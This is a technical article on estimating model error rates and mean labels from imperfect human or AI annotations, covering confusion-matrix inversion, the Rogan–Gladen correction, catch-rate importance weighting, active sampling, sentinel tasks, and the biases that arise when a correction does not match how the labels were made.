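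where C is the confusion matrix. This returns 80%, 15% and 5%. The method does not require errors to be spread evenly. In the earlier five-class example, where that assumption turned a true share of 5% into 7.8%, inverting the actual matrix gives 5%.

The inverse exists only if different true shares always produce different observed shares. According to *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), this is also the condition for recovering the true shares at all. The condition fails if the moderators cannot tell spam from abuse and label both in the same proportions, because any split of the remaining 20% of posts between the two would then produce the same observed shares. It also fails if the label proportions for one class are a blend of those for others. If posts in a fourth class, "borderline", drew labels in proportions exactly halfway between those for fine posts and those for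 abuse, 10% borderline posts would produce the same observed shares as an extra 5% fine posts and an extra 5% abuse.

According to *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023), the matrix is invertible when the labeller is reasonably accurate on every class. More than 50% accuracy on each class is enough. With two classes, the determinant of the matrix, which must be nonzero for an inverse to exist, equals Youden's J.

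Inverting a nearly singular matrix magnifies noise, as a small J does. More classes also mean more rates to measure, with two free rates for two classes and thirty for six. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) finds that precision depends on the class with the fewest labelled examples.

Lee and colleagues tested the six-class version on 1,000 simulated reviews, scored from "strong reject" to "strong accept" by a judge who favoured the middle of the scale. Correction reduced the sum of the gaps between estimated and true counts from about 167 reviews to 50, but the improvement was uneven across classes. For "weak reject", the judge's count was about 22 too high, while the corrected count was 20 too low and had a standard error more than three times as large. When some classes are rare, Lee and colleagues suggest merging them or assuming that judges mostly confuse neighbouring scores.

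### Accuracy, precision and recall from crowd labels

In blind labelling, an annotator may be better at recognising posts that break the rules than posts that do not, or the reverse. The catch rate q then depends on which mistakes the model makes, so two models can have different values of q with the same annotator.

*Cleaning Crowdsourced Labels Using Oracles For Supervised Learning* (Dolatshah, Teoh and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem with a system called TARS. TARS takes the annotators' error rates for each true label as given. It estimates how many of the model's "yes" answers are right and wrong, and does the same separately for the "no" answers. It makes these estimates item by item, using the adjusted loss of Natarajan and colleagues with unequal flip rates. When every item has the same error rates, the result is the same as applying the Rogan–Gladen correction separately to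 the items the model called "yes" and to the rest.

In the running case, suppose a blind annotator says "yes" to 80% of the posts that break the rules and 5% of those that do not. The model answered "yes" 310 times and was right 280 times. On average, the annotator would agree with 225.5 of the 310, or 72.7%. The corrected share of right answers is (0.727 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 90.3%, or 280 posts, so 30 of the model's "yes" answers were wrong. Among the 690 "no" answers, the annotator would say "yes" to 49.5 on average, and the same calculation gives 20 that should have been "yes", for a total of 50 errors.

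These counts also give the model's precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are right, 90.3%) and its recall (the share of rule-breaking posts it finds, 280 of 300, or 93.3%). Dolatshah and colleagues prove that their estimate of accuracy is unbiased. Their estimates of precision, recall and the F-score are biased because each divides one noisy estimate by another, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

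They compared TARS with a naive method that treats the crowd's labels as true. On artificial data, raising the sample from 100 to 1,000 cut the error of TARS to about a third but left the naive method's error almost unchanged, as expected if that error is mostly bias. Three of their four real datasets had simulated label noise. On two of these, TARS came very close to the true accuracy, and on the third it was further off but still better than the naive method. The fourth dataset is more informative because its labels came from 24 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some of them mislabelled as many as 40% of the items in one class, but none mislabelled more than 20% of those in the other. On this dataset, TARS had less than half the naive method's error in estimating the F-score. In all these tests, TARS took the workers' error rates as inputs, and any mistake in those rates would carry through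 to its estimates.

### Carrying the rates over to a new population

Measuring q requires a reasonable number of wrong answers, and a good model produces few. An evaluator may therefore want to measure the rates on a calibration set with many errors and apply them to a population with few. This can work because q depends only on how wrong answers are labelled and r only on how right answers are labelled, so adding more wrong answers of the same kind changes neither rate.

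Other measures of the annotator's accuracy do change with the share of wrong answers in the set. On the half-and-half set, 97% of the cautious annotator's flags are correct and 23% of the accepted answers are wrong. In the running case, those figures are 65% and 1.6%. Applying the first pair to the running case would give an estimated error rate of 27% instead of 5%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased when the model's accuracy differed between the calibration and test sets, but several alternatives that use expert labels were biased.

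In this situation, which machine-learning researchers call label shift, the proportions of the true classes change but the distribution of items within each class stays the same. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) shows that the confusion rates for each true class are then the same in both populations.

The condition is that wrong answers are equally easy to catch in both populations, and right answers are equally likely to be wrongly flagged. A better model may not meet the first requirement. Suppose the cautious annotator's 70% catch rate is an average over equal numbers of obvious errors, caught 90% of the time, and subtle ones, caught 50% of the time. If a new model makes only subtle errors, on 2% of its answers, the annotator flags 2.96% of answers and the correction gives an error rate of 1.4%.

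Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023) found that such variation causes little bias if the calibration items are a simple random sample of the target population, because the average rates are then the right ones. A calibration set enriched with errors is not a simple random sample, but it can still give valid rates if the evaluator draws separate random samples of the population's right and wrong answers. This requires knowing which answers are right.

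The rates may also differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), an AI judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, and J was 0.53 for one model and 0.18 for the other. Applying one set of rates to both put the better model 22 points behind, when it was really about 5 points ahead. Dividing by a small J magnified the error from the mismatched rates.

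## How does importance weighting correct labels made by checking a model's answer?

An annotator who checks a model's answers leaves most of them unchanged, so most of the labels are the model's own answers. Yin and colleagues base their correction on this. They assume that the annotator never changes a right answer, so every wrong label is a model error that the annotator missed. The evaluator can account for the missed errors by giving more weight to the changes the annotator did make.

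### Why dividing by the catch rate removes the bias

For a single item, let f be the model's answer, T the true label and Y the label the annotator submits. "Yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, although the argument also covers numerical labels. X is what the evaluator knows about the item beforehand, such as the text of a post, and E[… | X] is the average over items with the same X.

1. Let C be 1 if the annotator catches the model's error and 0 otherwise. Then Y − f = C × (T − f) for every item. If the model is right, both sides are zero. If it is wrong and the annotator catches the error, Y equals T, so both sides equal T − f. If the annotator misses the error, Y equals f and both sides are zero again.
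2. Averaging both sides gives E[Y − f | X] = E[C × (T − f) | X].
3. The annotator catches a share q of the errors. If this share is the same whatever the size and direction of the error, the average of the product is q times the average of T − f, so E[Y − f | X] = q × E[T − f | X].
4. Dividing by q and adding f gives E[f + (Y − f)/q | X] = E[T | X].

Averaging over all items then gives the mean label, θ. The evaluator estimates θ by taking the average of the model's answers and adding the average change divided by q.

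In the running case, the checker with q = 0.8 and no false alarms reduces the model's 310 "yes" answers to 302, a net change of −8. Dividing this change by 0.8 gives −10, and 310 − 10 = 300, the true number. The division gives each change a weight of 1/q = 1.25, so four changes count as five, which makes up for one missed error.

### The error rate and its precision

For the model's error rate, the evaluator only has to count the changes. When the false-alarm rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen correction reduces to

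p = flagged share / q.

In the running case, this gives 40/0.8 = 50 errors, or 5%.

With no false alarms, the estimate is much more precise. The flagged share of 4% has a standard error of 0.62 percentage points, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.77 points for the corrected error rate. Perfect labels on the same posts would give 0.69, and a blind annotator who is 80% accurate gives 2.2. Split in the same way as Warner's formula, the variance is

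variance = p(1 − p)/n + p(1 − q)/(nq).

The second term, which comes from the checker's misses, shrinks as the model improves, unlike the corresponding term for a blind annotator. When the true error rate is 1%, it takes about 1.25 of the checker's labels to match one perfect label, compared with 46 of the blind annotator's.

Guo applied this correction to an annotator's judgements of whether the published labels of 200 images were right. The images came from the sketches and other non-ImageNet sources in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of photographs and drawings that a classifier had failed on. The annotator could decide on 143 of the labels and judged 41% of those wrong. On control images with known answers, the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels and rejected none of the 15 right ones. The catch rate is therefore 10/14, or 71%, and the corrected share of wrong labels is 57%, with a 95% interval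 from 40% to 90%.

Fifteen right labels are too few to show that the annotator never rejects a right label. Someone who wrongly rejects 10% of right labels would still accept all 15 about a fifth of the time, and with that error rate the corrected share would be 50%. Beck and colleagues also found that people reject right answers, so an evaluator should check whether the annotator does.

### Checking only some of the answers

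Evaluators can save money by checking only some of the answers, and they learn more per check if they focus on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose the model is unsure about 200 of the 1,000 posts and wrong on 40 of them, and confident about the other 800 and wrong on 10 of them. The evaluator has the budget for 200 checks, and selects each post in the first group with probability 0.5 and each post in the second with probability 0.125, which gives about 100 posts from each group.

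An annotator who caught every error would find, on average, 20 in the unsure group and 1.25 in the confident group. Together, these are 10.6% of the posts checked, more than twice the true error rate, because the sample contains too many unsure posts. Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias by counting each error found as 1 divided by the probability that its post was selected. The total is then 20/0.5 + 1.25/0.125 = 40 + 10 = 50 errors. Survey statisticians have used such weights since the 1950s, and the standard version is named after Horvitz and Thompson, who published it in 1952.

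Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine these weights with a model's predictions. Let π be the probability of selecting an item, and let ξ be 1 if the evaluator selects it and 0 if not. Their estimate of the mean label is the average over all items of

f + (Y − f) × ξ/π.

Every item contributes the model's answer to the estimate. If someone checks the item, it also contributes the difference between the label and the model's answer, scaled up to represent similar unchecked items. If π, the probability that an item is checked, is the same for every item, this is the estimator used in prediction-powered inference.

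They tested this "active inference" on a Pew Research Center survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election. They estimated the share of people who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging, using a model that predicted each person's answer from age, education, party and similar facts. For the same interval width, active inference needed over 85% fewer labels than a plain random sample without a model, and about 25% fewer than a random sample combined with the model's predictions. If the plain sample needed 100 labels, the random sample with predictions would need about 20 and active inference about 15, so most of the saving came from using predictions.

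On protein data, the savings were over 75% and 20–25%. In both cases, Zrnic and Candès assumed that every label they collected was correct. They also found that a poor model could make active sampling worse than uniform sampling, as happened in the survey when they trained the model on only 10 people and did not update it.

### The full estimator

A missed error has the same effect on the estimate as an error in an item that nobody checked: in both cases the model's wrong answer stays. An annotator who checks everything and catches 80% of errors is therefore statistically equivalent to a perfect annotator who checks a random 80% of items. For this reason, Yin and colleagues can treat the catch rate as one more probability to divide by. Their estimate of the mean label is the average over all items of

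f + (Y − f) × ξζ / ((1 − ρ)πq).

The extra symbols come from sentinel tasks, for which the evaluator deliberately shows the annotator a wrong answer to reward careful checking. Each selected item becomes a sentinel with probability ρ, and ζ is 1 for an ordinary task and 0 for a sentinel. The three parts of the weight each allow for errors that the evaluator does not see:

- ξ/π allows for items that the evaluator did not select.
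- ζ/(1 − ρ) allows for selected items that became sentinels. The annotator's response to a planted error is not evidence about the model's own answer, so the estimator leaves it out.
- 1/q allows for errors that the annotator saw and missed.

To estimate the error rate, the evaluator weights each changed answer as before, but counts it as 1 whatever the direction of the change. Suppose a fifth of the tasks in the example are sentinels and q is 0.8. A change to an unsure answer then counts as 1/(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 3.125 errors, and a change to a confident one as 12.5. On average, the annotator changes 12.8 unsure answers and 0.8 confident ones, which gives 40 + 10 = 50 errors.

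Yin and colleagues prove that the estimate of the mean label is unbiased and approximately normal in large samples, so the usual intervals apply if q is known. Its variance is

variance = (1/n) × (variance of T + E[(T − f)² × (1/((1 − ρ)πq) − 1)]).

The first part is the ordinary sampling variation that would remain if a perfect annotator checked everything. The second part comes only from items that the model gets wrong, and it is larger when the weights are large.

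Large weights also make the normal approximation less reliable. In the example, more than 40% of the time the annotator would change none of the confident answers, and the estimated error rate would then average only 4%. Each change to a confident answer would raise the estimate by 1.25 percentage points.

### Which answers to check

Let τ be the expected squared error of the model's answer, given X. For yes/no questions, this is the probability that the answer is wrong. If q is the same for all items, the evaluator can minimise the variance for a given number of checks by making π proportional to the square root of τ. This works because a small increase in π reduces the variance in proportion to τ/π². In the best allocation, this ratio is the same for every item, since otherwise moving checks from one item to another would reduce the variance. Zrnic and Candès derive this rule for perfect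 labels, and Yin and colleagues find that it still holds when annotators miss errors.

In the example, the model is wrong on 20% of the unsure posts and 1.25% of the confident ones, a ratio of 16 to 1. The square root of 16 is 4, so the evaluator should be four times as likely to select an unsure post as a confident one. The probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 have this ratio. The next table gives standard errors in percentage points for several ways of choosing 200 of the 1,000 posts to send to an annotator.

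| Design | Error rate | Mean label |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling, annotator catches every error | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Square-root rule, annotator catches every error | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Square-root rule, annotator catches 80% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Square-root rule, annotator catches 80%, one task in five is a sentinel | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Here the misses and the sentinels together reduce precision by as much as the square-root rule increases it. The sentinels may still be useful, because without them the catch rate might be much lower than 80%.

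Without the square root, π would be proportional to the error probability itself, and the selection probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.05. The estimate would then be no more precise than under uniform sampling, because the few errors found among confident answers would have very large weights.

In practice, nobody knows the true error probabilities. For yes/no labels, Zrnic and Candès make π proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the answer it did not give, rather than to the square root of that probability. They then mix this rule with uniform sampling, so that a confident wrong answer still has a reasonable chance of being selected. In the example, an equal mix gives exactly the same probabilities as the square-root rule. In general, the best mix depends on the data, and they choose it using earlier labelled data when they have any.

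*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) sets the mix by estimating how well the model's uncertainty scores reflect its errors. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to statistics that average over pairs or larger groups of items, such as Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree.

### When some errors are easier to catch than others

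Step 3 of the proof assumes that, among items with the same X, the chance of catching an error does not depend on its size or direction. Yin and colleagues take this step in their proof without comment.

For yes/no labels, the assumption allows the annotator to catch wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers at different rates if the model always gives the same answer to the same item. X then determines the model's answer, and when a "yes" is wrong, the correct label must be "no". The evaluator needs to use a separate q for "yes" and "no" answers, because a single q for both can bias the result.

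Suppose the annotator in the running case checks all 1,000 posts and catches 27 of the 30 wrong "yes" answers (90%) but only 13 of the 20 wrong "no" answers (65%). The annotator has still caught 40 of the 50 errors, so the overall catch rate is still 0.8 and the estimated error rate is still 5%, but the estimated mean label is now wrong.

| Estimate | Calculation | Mean label |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers alone | 310 | 0.310 |
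| Annotator's labels, uncorrected | 310 − 27 + 13 | 0.296 |
| Corrected with q = 0.8 throughout | 310 − 14/0.8 | 0.2925 |
| Corrected with a separate q for each answer | 310 − 27/0.9 + 13/0.65 | 0.300 |

With a single q, the corrected mean is further from the truth than the uncorrected one. The annotator's labels contain too few "yes" answers because the annotator catches a larger share of the wrong "yes" answers than of the wrong "no" answers, and dividing by 0.8 magnifies this shortfall.

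The error rate was correct only because 0.8 is the average catch rate for this model's mix of errors. If another model gave 10 wrong "yes" answers and 40 wrong "no" answers, the same annotator would catch 9 + 26 = 35 of them. Dividing by 0.8 would give about 44 errors instead of 50.

Such differences do occur. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists chest X-rays with made-up AI results, some deliberately wrong. When the AI result was "normal" for a patient with lung cancer, the radiologists still recommended a follow-up scan 67–79% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the result. When it was "abnormal" for a patient without cancer, they overruled it only 14–20% of the time.

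Differences between the cases explain part of the gap. Without any AI result, the radiologists recommended a scan for about half of the patients in the second group and missed only 3% of the cancers in the first. The study was also small, with five radiologists in the analysis and 12 wrong results. Even so, a single catch rate would describe these readers poorly.

A language model acting as the reviewer can be even more lopsided. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions and asked it to correct them. The model removed 71% of the wrong entries the researchers had added, but restored only 10% of the right entries they had deleted. It also proposed removing an average of about two entries from each list that had no errors, so the assumption of no false alarms fails here too.

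With numerical labels, the size of the error also matters. Suppose a model counts people in 100 photographs. It overcounts by one person in 10 of them and by ten people in another 10, an average overcount of 1.1 per photograph. An annotator who catches 60% of the small errors and all of the large ones has an overall catch rate of 80% and removes 6 + 100 = 106 surplus people. Dividing by 0.8 gives 132.5, for an estimated overcount of 1.3 per photograph. Without the correction, the estimate would be 1.06, which is closer to the true 1.1. Yin and colleagues recognise the problem when they discuss how to design sentinels for numerical tasks. They note that a careful worker may reasonably accept a small deviation, while a large one may be obvious.

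### The survey and protein experiments

Yin and colleagues tested the full method on the same survey and protein datasets that Zrnic and Candès had used. In the survey, they estimated approval of Biden's and Donald Trump's messaging. In the protein data, they estimated how strongly phosphorylation, a chemical modification, is associated with a protein region having no fixed structure. The AI system AlphaFold predicted the structures.

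The researchers simulated the annotators, who behaved exactly as the correction assumes. The catch rate equalled the annotator's effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, and effort depended on the payment scheme.

The researchers compared their method with active inference, uniform sampling combined with the model's predictions, and a classical estimate that uses only labels. They set payments in these three baselines to produce an effort of 0.8. For the same interval width, their method cost about 80% less in the survey and about 70% less in the protein study. The 90% intervals of all four methods contained the true value about 90% of the time. The researchers' method also gave narrower intervals for the relationship between age and income in census data, so it is not limited to yes/no labels.

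Most of these savings probably come from how the new method pays and audits the annotators, which is its main difference from the baselines. Dividing by q does not explain the savings, because the active and uniform baselines divide by the same q, and the classical one corrects for missed errors with the symmetric-noise correction. The active baseline also concentrates its checks on uncertain items.

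The correction removes bias, and how much that matters depends on the quantity the evaluator wants. With q = 0.8, uncorrected labels leave a fifth of the gap between the model's average answer and the true mean. In the running case that gap is one percentage point, so the mean of the uncorrected labels is off by only 0.2 points, but the uncorrected error rate is a full point too low.

The simulated annotators catch wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers at the same rate and never reject a right answer. The simulation builds in both assumptions, so testing whether they are realistic would require an experiment with real annotators.

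### A different importance weighting, for training classifiers

Importance weighting also has another meaning in research on noisy labels. Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, use weights to train a classifier on labels that flip at random, with a separate flip rate for each true class. They multiply the loss on each training example by the probability of its label under clean labelling, divided by the probability of the same label under noisy labelling. This weight works out as

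(P(label | X) − s) / ((1 − s − t) × P(label | X)),

where P(label | X) is the probability that an item with features X receives this noisy label, s is the rate at which the opposite true label flips into this one, and t is the rate of flips in the other direction.

Suppose both flip rates are 20%, and posts with certain features are labelled "yes" 74% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen correction, applied to just these posts, gives the probability that such a post is truly a "yes" as (0.74 − 0.20)/0.60 = 90%. Among these posts, those labelled "yes" therefore get a weight of 0.90/0.74 = 1.22, and those labelled "no" get 0.10/0.26 = 0.38. The classifier still trains on the "no" labels, but they count for less. Unlike some of the adjusted losses of Natarajan and colleagues, these weights are never negative, so a loss that was easy to minimise remains easy to minimise.

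Yin and colleagues instead weight only the answers that an annotator changes. These weights are always at least 1 because each change also represents errors that nobody caught. Their method also requires less information. Liu and Tao need both flip rates and an estimate of P(label | X) for every training example, which is hard to obtain when items have many features. Correcting labels from a check requires only the catch rate, plus the selection and sentinel probabilities, which the evaluator chooses.

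## What goes wrong when the correction does not match how the labels were made?

The symmetric-noise and importance-weighted corrections are both special cases of the Rogan–Gladen correction:

p = (flagged share − r) / (q − r).

Importance weighting sets the false-alarm rate r to 0, because it assumes that an annotator never marks a right answer as wrong. The symmetric-noise correction sets r to 1 − q, where q is the share of errors the annotator catches, because it assumes that an annotator is as likely to misjudge a right answer as a wrong one. Two evaluators can therefore agree that an annotator catches 80% of errors and still assume different false-alarm rates: 0 under importance weighting and 20% under the symmetric-noise correction.

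It is easy to pick the wrong correction. Yin and colleagues note that major labelling platforms let a model fill in provisional labels for annotators to review. A team that turns this feature on but keeps its old analysis will apply a correction for blind labels to labels made by checking the model's. An evaluator makes the opposite mistake by measuring an annotator's catch rate with planted errors, then dividing by that rate on a project where annotators never see the model's answers.

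### The bias from a wrong false-alarm rate

Suppose an evaluator knows q but assumes a false-alarm rate of r′ when the real rate is r. The flagged share is qp + r(1 − p). Subtracting r′, which is the same as r′p + r′(1 − p), leaves (q − r′)p + (r − r′)(1 − p). Dividing by q − r′ gives

estimate = p + (r − r′)(1 − p) / (q − r′).

The second term is the bias. It is proportional to 1 − p, the share of answers that are right, so it is largest for the most accurate models.

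For labels made by checking, r is 0. If the evaluator uses the symmetric formula with a = q, then r′ is 1 − q and the bias is

−(1 − q)(1 − p) / (2q − 1).

In the running example, the checker with q = 0.8 changes 4% of the answers. The symmetric formula gives (0.04 − 0.20) / 0.60 = −26.7%, because it subtracts 20 points for false alarms that the checker did not make.

For blind labels, q is a and r is 1 − a. If the evaluator divides the disagreement rate by a, then r′ is 0 and the bias is

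(1 − a)(1 − p) / a.

A blind annotator who is 80% accurate disagrees with the model on 23% of the answers, and dividing by the annotator's accuracy gives 0.23 / 0.80 = 28.75%. This time the evaluator has not subtracted the 190 false alarms, and the division increases them by a quarter.

The next table repeats both mistakes for better and worse annotators. The true error rate is always 5%.

| Catch rate or label accuracy | Checked labels, uncorrected | Checked labels, symmetric formula | Blind labels, uncorrected | Blind labels, divided by a |
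|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 6.0% |
| 95% | 4.8% | −0.3% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 4.5% | −6.9% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| 80% | 4.0% | −26.7% | 23.0% | 28.8% |
| 60% | 3.0% | −185% | 41.0% | 68.3% |

In every row, the wrong correction is worse than no correction. For the checker with q = 0.8, the uncorrected figure is one point too low and the "corrected" figure is almost 32 points too low. Using a slightly wrong catch rate in the right formula does little harm here. For example, dividing by 0.85 instead of 0.80 gives 4.7%.

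An evaluator who gets a negative error rate can at least tell that something is wrong, unless the software replaces negative estimates with zero, which makes the model appear perfect. If the model is bad enough, the estimate is positive and the evaluator gets no such warning. With q = 0.8, the symmetric formula gives a positive estimate for checked labels whenever the true error rate is above 25%. If the true rate is 40%, the estimate is 20%, which looks reasonable.

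The opposite mistake is not apparent from the result, because the expected figures are all possible error rates. As the true error rate goes from 0 to 100%, the expected disagreement rate of a blind annotator who is 80% accurate goes from 20% to 80%. Dividing by 0.8 gives figures between 25% and 100%, so a perfect model would appear to be wrong a quarter of the time.

Neither mistake changes the order of two models labelled in the same way. If their true error rates are 5% and 10%, using the symmetric formula on checked labels gives estimates of −26.7% and −20%, which widens the five-point gap to 6.7 points. Using division on blind labels gives 28.75% and 32.5%, which narrows the gap to 3.75 points. A team that only ranks models may therefore not notice the problem until someone asks for the error rate itself.

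### How the mean label can hide the mistake

The same two mistakes bias the mean label, but by amounts that depend on how common "yes" is. If the checker catches wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers at the same rate, the average of the checked labels is f̄ + q(θ − f̄). Putting this into the symmetric formula for the mean and subtracting θ gives a bias of

(1 − q)(f̄ + θ − 1) / (2q − 1).

For blind labels, the average is θa + (1 − θ)(1 − a). If the evaluator treats the differences from the model's answers as corrections and divides them by a, the bias is

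(1 − a)(1 − f̄ − θ) / a.

In the running case, the true mean is 0.30 and f̄ + θ is 0.61. The checked labels average 0.302, and applying the symmetric formula to them gives 0.17. The blind labels average 0.38, and applying the importance-weighted formula to them gives 0.31 + 0.07/0.8, or about 0.40. The two biases have opposite signs, and both are zero when f̄ + θ = 1.

The wrong formula most often gives the right average when the dataset is balanced. The symmetric formula moves the observed average away from one half by dividing its distance from one half by 2q − 1, so an average of exactly one half doesn't change. Suppose an evaluator tests the method on 1,000 posts, of which 500 break the rules, and the model makes 25 mistakes in each direction. The checked labels average 0.5, and the symmetric formula returns 0.5, which is correct. But on the same posts, it would estimate the model's error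 rate at −26.7%, as before.

Researchers often balance test sets on purpose, so a faulty analysis could realistically pass a trial on balanced data and then fail in use. A better trial would use a population in which "yes" is rare or very common, or would also estimate the error rate. The bias in that estimate vanishes only if the annotator is perfect or the model is always wrong.

### The catch rate and the accuracy of checked labels

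Both formulas need a number between 0 and 1 that describes the annotator's reliability, and it is tempting to use "accuracy" for it. When an annotator labels blind and is equally accurate on everything, this works because q and a are the same number. When an annotator checks answers without raising false alarms, they are different. A final label is then wrong only if the model was wrong and the annotator missed the error, so

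label accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q).

In the running case, the labels are 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 99% accurate, even though the checker misses a fifth of the model's errors. If the model's error rate were 1% instead of 5%, the same checker would produce labels that are 99.8% accurate.

An evaluator who divided the changes by 0.99 would get an error rate of 4.04%, which is almost no correction. Using 0.99 in the symmetric formula gives 3.1%, because that formula subtracts one percentage point for false alarms even though all the labelling errors are misses.

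The evaluator also cannot calculate the catch rate from label accuracy, because q = 1 − (1 − a)/p, and p is the error rate being estimated. Auditing a random sample of the final labels gets around this if there are no false alarms. Every model error has then either been changed or is still there, so the error rate is the share of labels changed plus the share of final labels that are wrong, or 4% + 1% = 5%. False alarms inflate this sum because each one counts twice, first as a change and then as a wrong label. A false-alarm rate of only 2% would raise the sum to 8.8%.

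### A baseline that could have either kind of label

In one case in Yin and colleagues' experiments, the form of the noise is unclear. To correct their "classical" baseline, which uses only the labels, they substitute the catch rate, 0.8, for label accuracy in the symmetric-noise formula. They justify assuming symmetric noise by saying that the baseline does not use the model to identify errors.

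The form of the noise depends on what the annotator saw. The appendix describes only one way of simulating labels, in which the annotator checks the model's answer. These labels are 1 − 0.2p accurate, and the symmetric formula is wrong for them. The formula would be right if the baseline's annotators had labelled blind with 80% accuracy, but the paper does not describe a blind simulation. It is therefore unclear from the paper which labels the baseline used, but the code that Yin and colleagues have released should show this.

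The reported results are only weak evidence that the labels were blind. The classical baseline's 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, as one would expect with blind labels. But checked labels would give the baseline a bias of (f̄ + θ − 1)/3, which is small if roughly half the respondents approve of a candidate's messaging. If f̄ and θ were both 0.55, the bias would be 3.3 percentage points, and the 90% interval from a simple random sample of 500 labels would contain the true value about 77% of the time. With 2,000 labels, it would do so only about 44% of the time, because the interval would be narrower and the bias the same. Good coverage therefore suggests either that the labels were blind or that responses were split evenly enough to hide the mismatch.

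If they were blind, comparing costs is also harder because an effort of 0.8 does not mean equal quality for every baseline. In the running case, estimating the mean label equally precisely takes about three times as many blind labels as checked ones, even if the evaluator ignores the model's answers on unchecked posts. Some of the advantage over the classical baseline would then come from showing annotators the model's answer. This does not affect the comparison with the other two baselines, which use the importance-weighted formula.

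Using one function for both kinds of reliability is also odd. In the simulation, the catch rate equals effort. If blind accuracy also equalled effort, an annotator who made no effort would get every yes/no question wrong, even though guessing would get half of them right.

### How often checkers reject right answers

Matching the formula to the workflow would be enough if checkers never rejected right answers, but the importance-weighted correction is very sensitive to such mistakes. Suppose the checker in the running case still catches 80% of errors but also changes 2% of the right answers. That adds 19 needless changes to the 40 good ones. Dividing the total of 59 by 0.8 gives about 74 errors, an estimated error rate of 7.4% instead of 5%. For a model with a true error rate of 1%, the estimate would be 3.5%.

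With this checker, the raw count of 5.9% is closer to the truth than the corrected figure. Dividing by q helps only if the misses it makes up for outweigh the false alarms it magnifies. In the running example, that requires a false-alarm rate below about 0.5%, or one needless change per 200 right answers. At a true error rate of 1%, the limit is about one in 1,100.

The needless changes affect the mean label differently. If the 19 changes are spread evenly over the right answers, about 6 turn a "yes" into a "no" and 13 turn a "no" into a "yes", which almost exactly offsets the checker's genuine corrections. The corrected mean is then 0.3098, practically the same as the model's own average of 0.31, so the 1,000 checks have barely changed the estimate.

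Beck and colleagues tested how well real people check emissions figures. Each participant judged ten figures, and only the last seven, four wrong and three right, counted towards the results. Overall, participants judged 66–68% of these correctly. They caught most of the slips in digits, years and categories, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules in the instructions.

If the four wrong figures were one of each kind (a digit slip, a wrong year, a wrong category and a broken rule), these results imply that participants caught about two thirds of the wrong figures and rejected about one third of the right ones. Even without that assumption, the average false-alarm rate is at least 26%, because 79% of participants rejected one of the right figures. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports an earlier analysis of the same experiment. Its regression coefficients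 correspond to about 37% needless corrections and 32% missed ones for the reference group.

The people checking the AI's answers missed errors about as often as they raised false alarms, so on average their mistakes looked more like symmetric noise than like the one-sided noise that importance weighting assumes. An evaluator who chose a formula from the workflow alone would have chosen importance weighting, which was the worse of the two here.

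However, this depends heavily on one hard item. Under the same assumption about the four wrong figures, participants rejected only about 10% of the other two correct figures. A checker with a 67% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate fits neither formula. In the running case, this checker would flag 12.9% of the answers. Dividing by 0.67 gives 19%, and the symmetric formula gives −59%. Only the formula with separate catch and false-alarm rates gives the correct 5%.

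*EduPanel* (2026) found a similar false-alarm rate among experts who checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. If a low agreement score counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of planted errors and flagged 10% of correct assessments. With those rates, dividing by q in the running case would give an estimated error rate of 26.6%, more than five times the true rate.

Neither study shows what the false-alarm rate would be for a good model on an easy task. More than half of the scored figures in the emissions experiment were wrong, and people who keep finding errors may become suspicious of everything. Some evidence against this is that participants whose first three figures were all wrong later rejected right figures only slightly more often than those whose first three were all right, a difference that could be chance. But even the second group saw four wrong figures in ten, far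 more than one in twenty.

The false-alarm rate also depends on what annotators must do to correct a label. Beck and colleagues required half of the participants to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This group rejected fewer figures, so they raised fewer false alarms and missed more errors. In their regression, the requirement lowers the rate of needless corrections in the reference group from about 37% to 32%. An evaluator who measures r with a "right or wrong?" button should not expect the same value when annotators have to supply the right answer.

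Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. Recruiting sceptics would therefore raise q but make the assumption that r = 0 less accurate.

### Testing the form of the noise

An evaluator can measure the false-alarm rate directly by mixing in model answers known to be right and counting how many the annotator changes. Sentinel tasks measure only the catch rate, because they always show a wrong answer.

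Yin and colleagues propose paying annotators a bonus for submitting the correct answer to a sentinel. With yes/no labels, an annotator could collect every bonus by reversing every answer without reading it. The theory excludes this by assuming that annotators never change a right answer. A real scheme would also have to penalise such changes, which it could detect by including answers already known to be right.

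A few such items are enough to tell the two textbook forms apart. If an annotator with a catch rate of 80% made symmetric errors, the chance of accepting 20 right answers in a row would be about 1%. Showing that r is low enough for division by q to be worthwhile takes many more items. In the running case, where the limit is about 0.5%, the annotator would have to accept about 640 right answers without a mistake before the evaluator could be 95% confident that r was below that limit. Estimating r and using the formula with both rates is usually more practical.

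The choice of items matters as much as their number. In the emissions experiment, one difficult figure out of three accounted for most of the false alarms. An evaluator who seeds only obviously right answers will miss the cases that cause most false alarms and measure a rate close to zero. It is better to draw the items at random from the model's right answers and have an expert confirm them, including those that look wrong at first.

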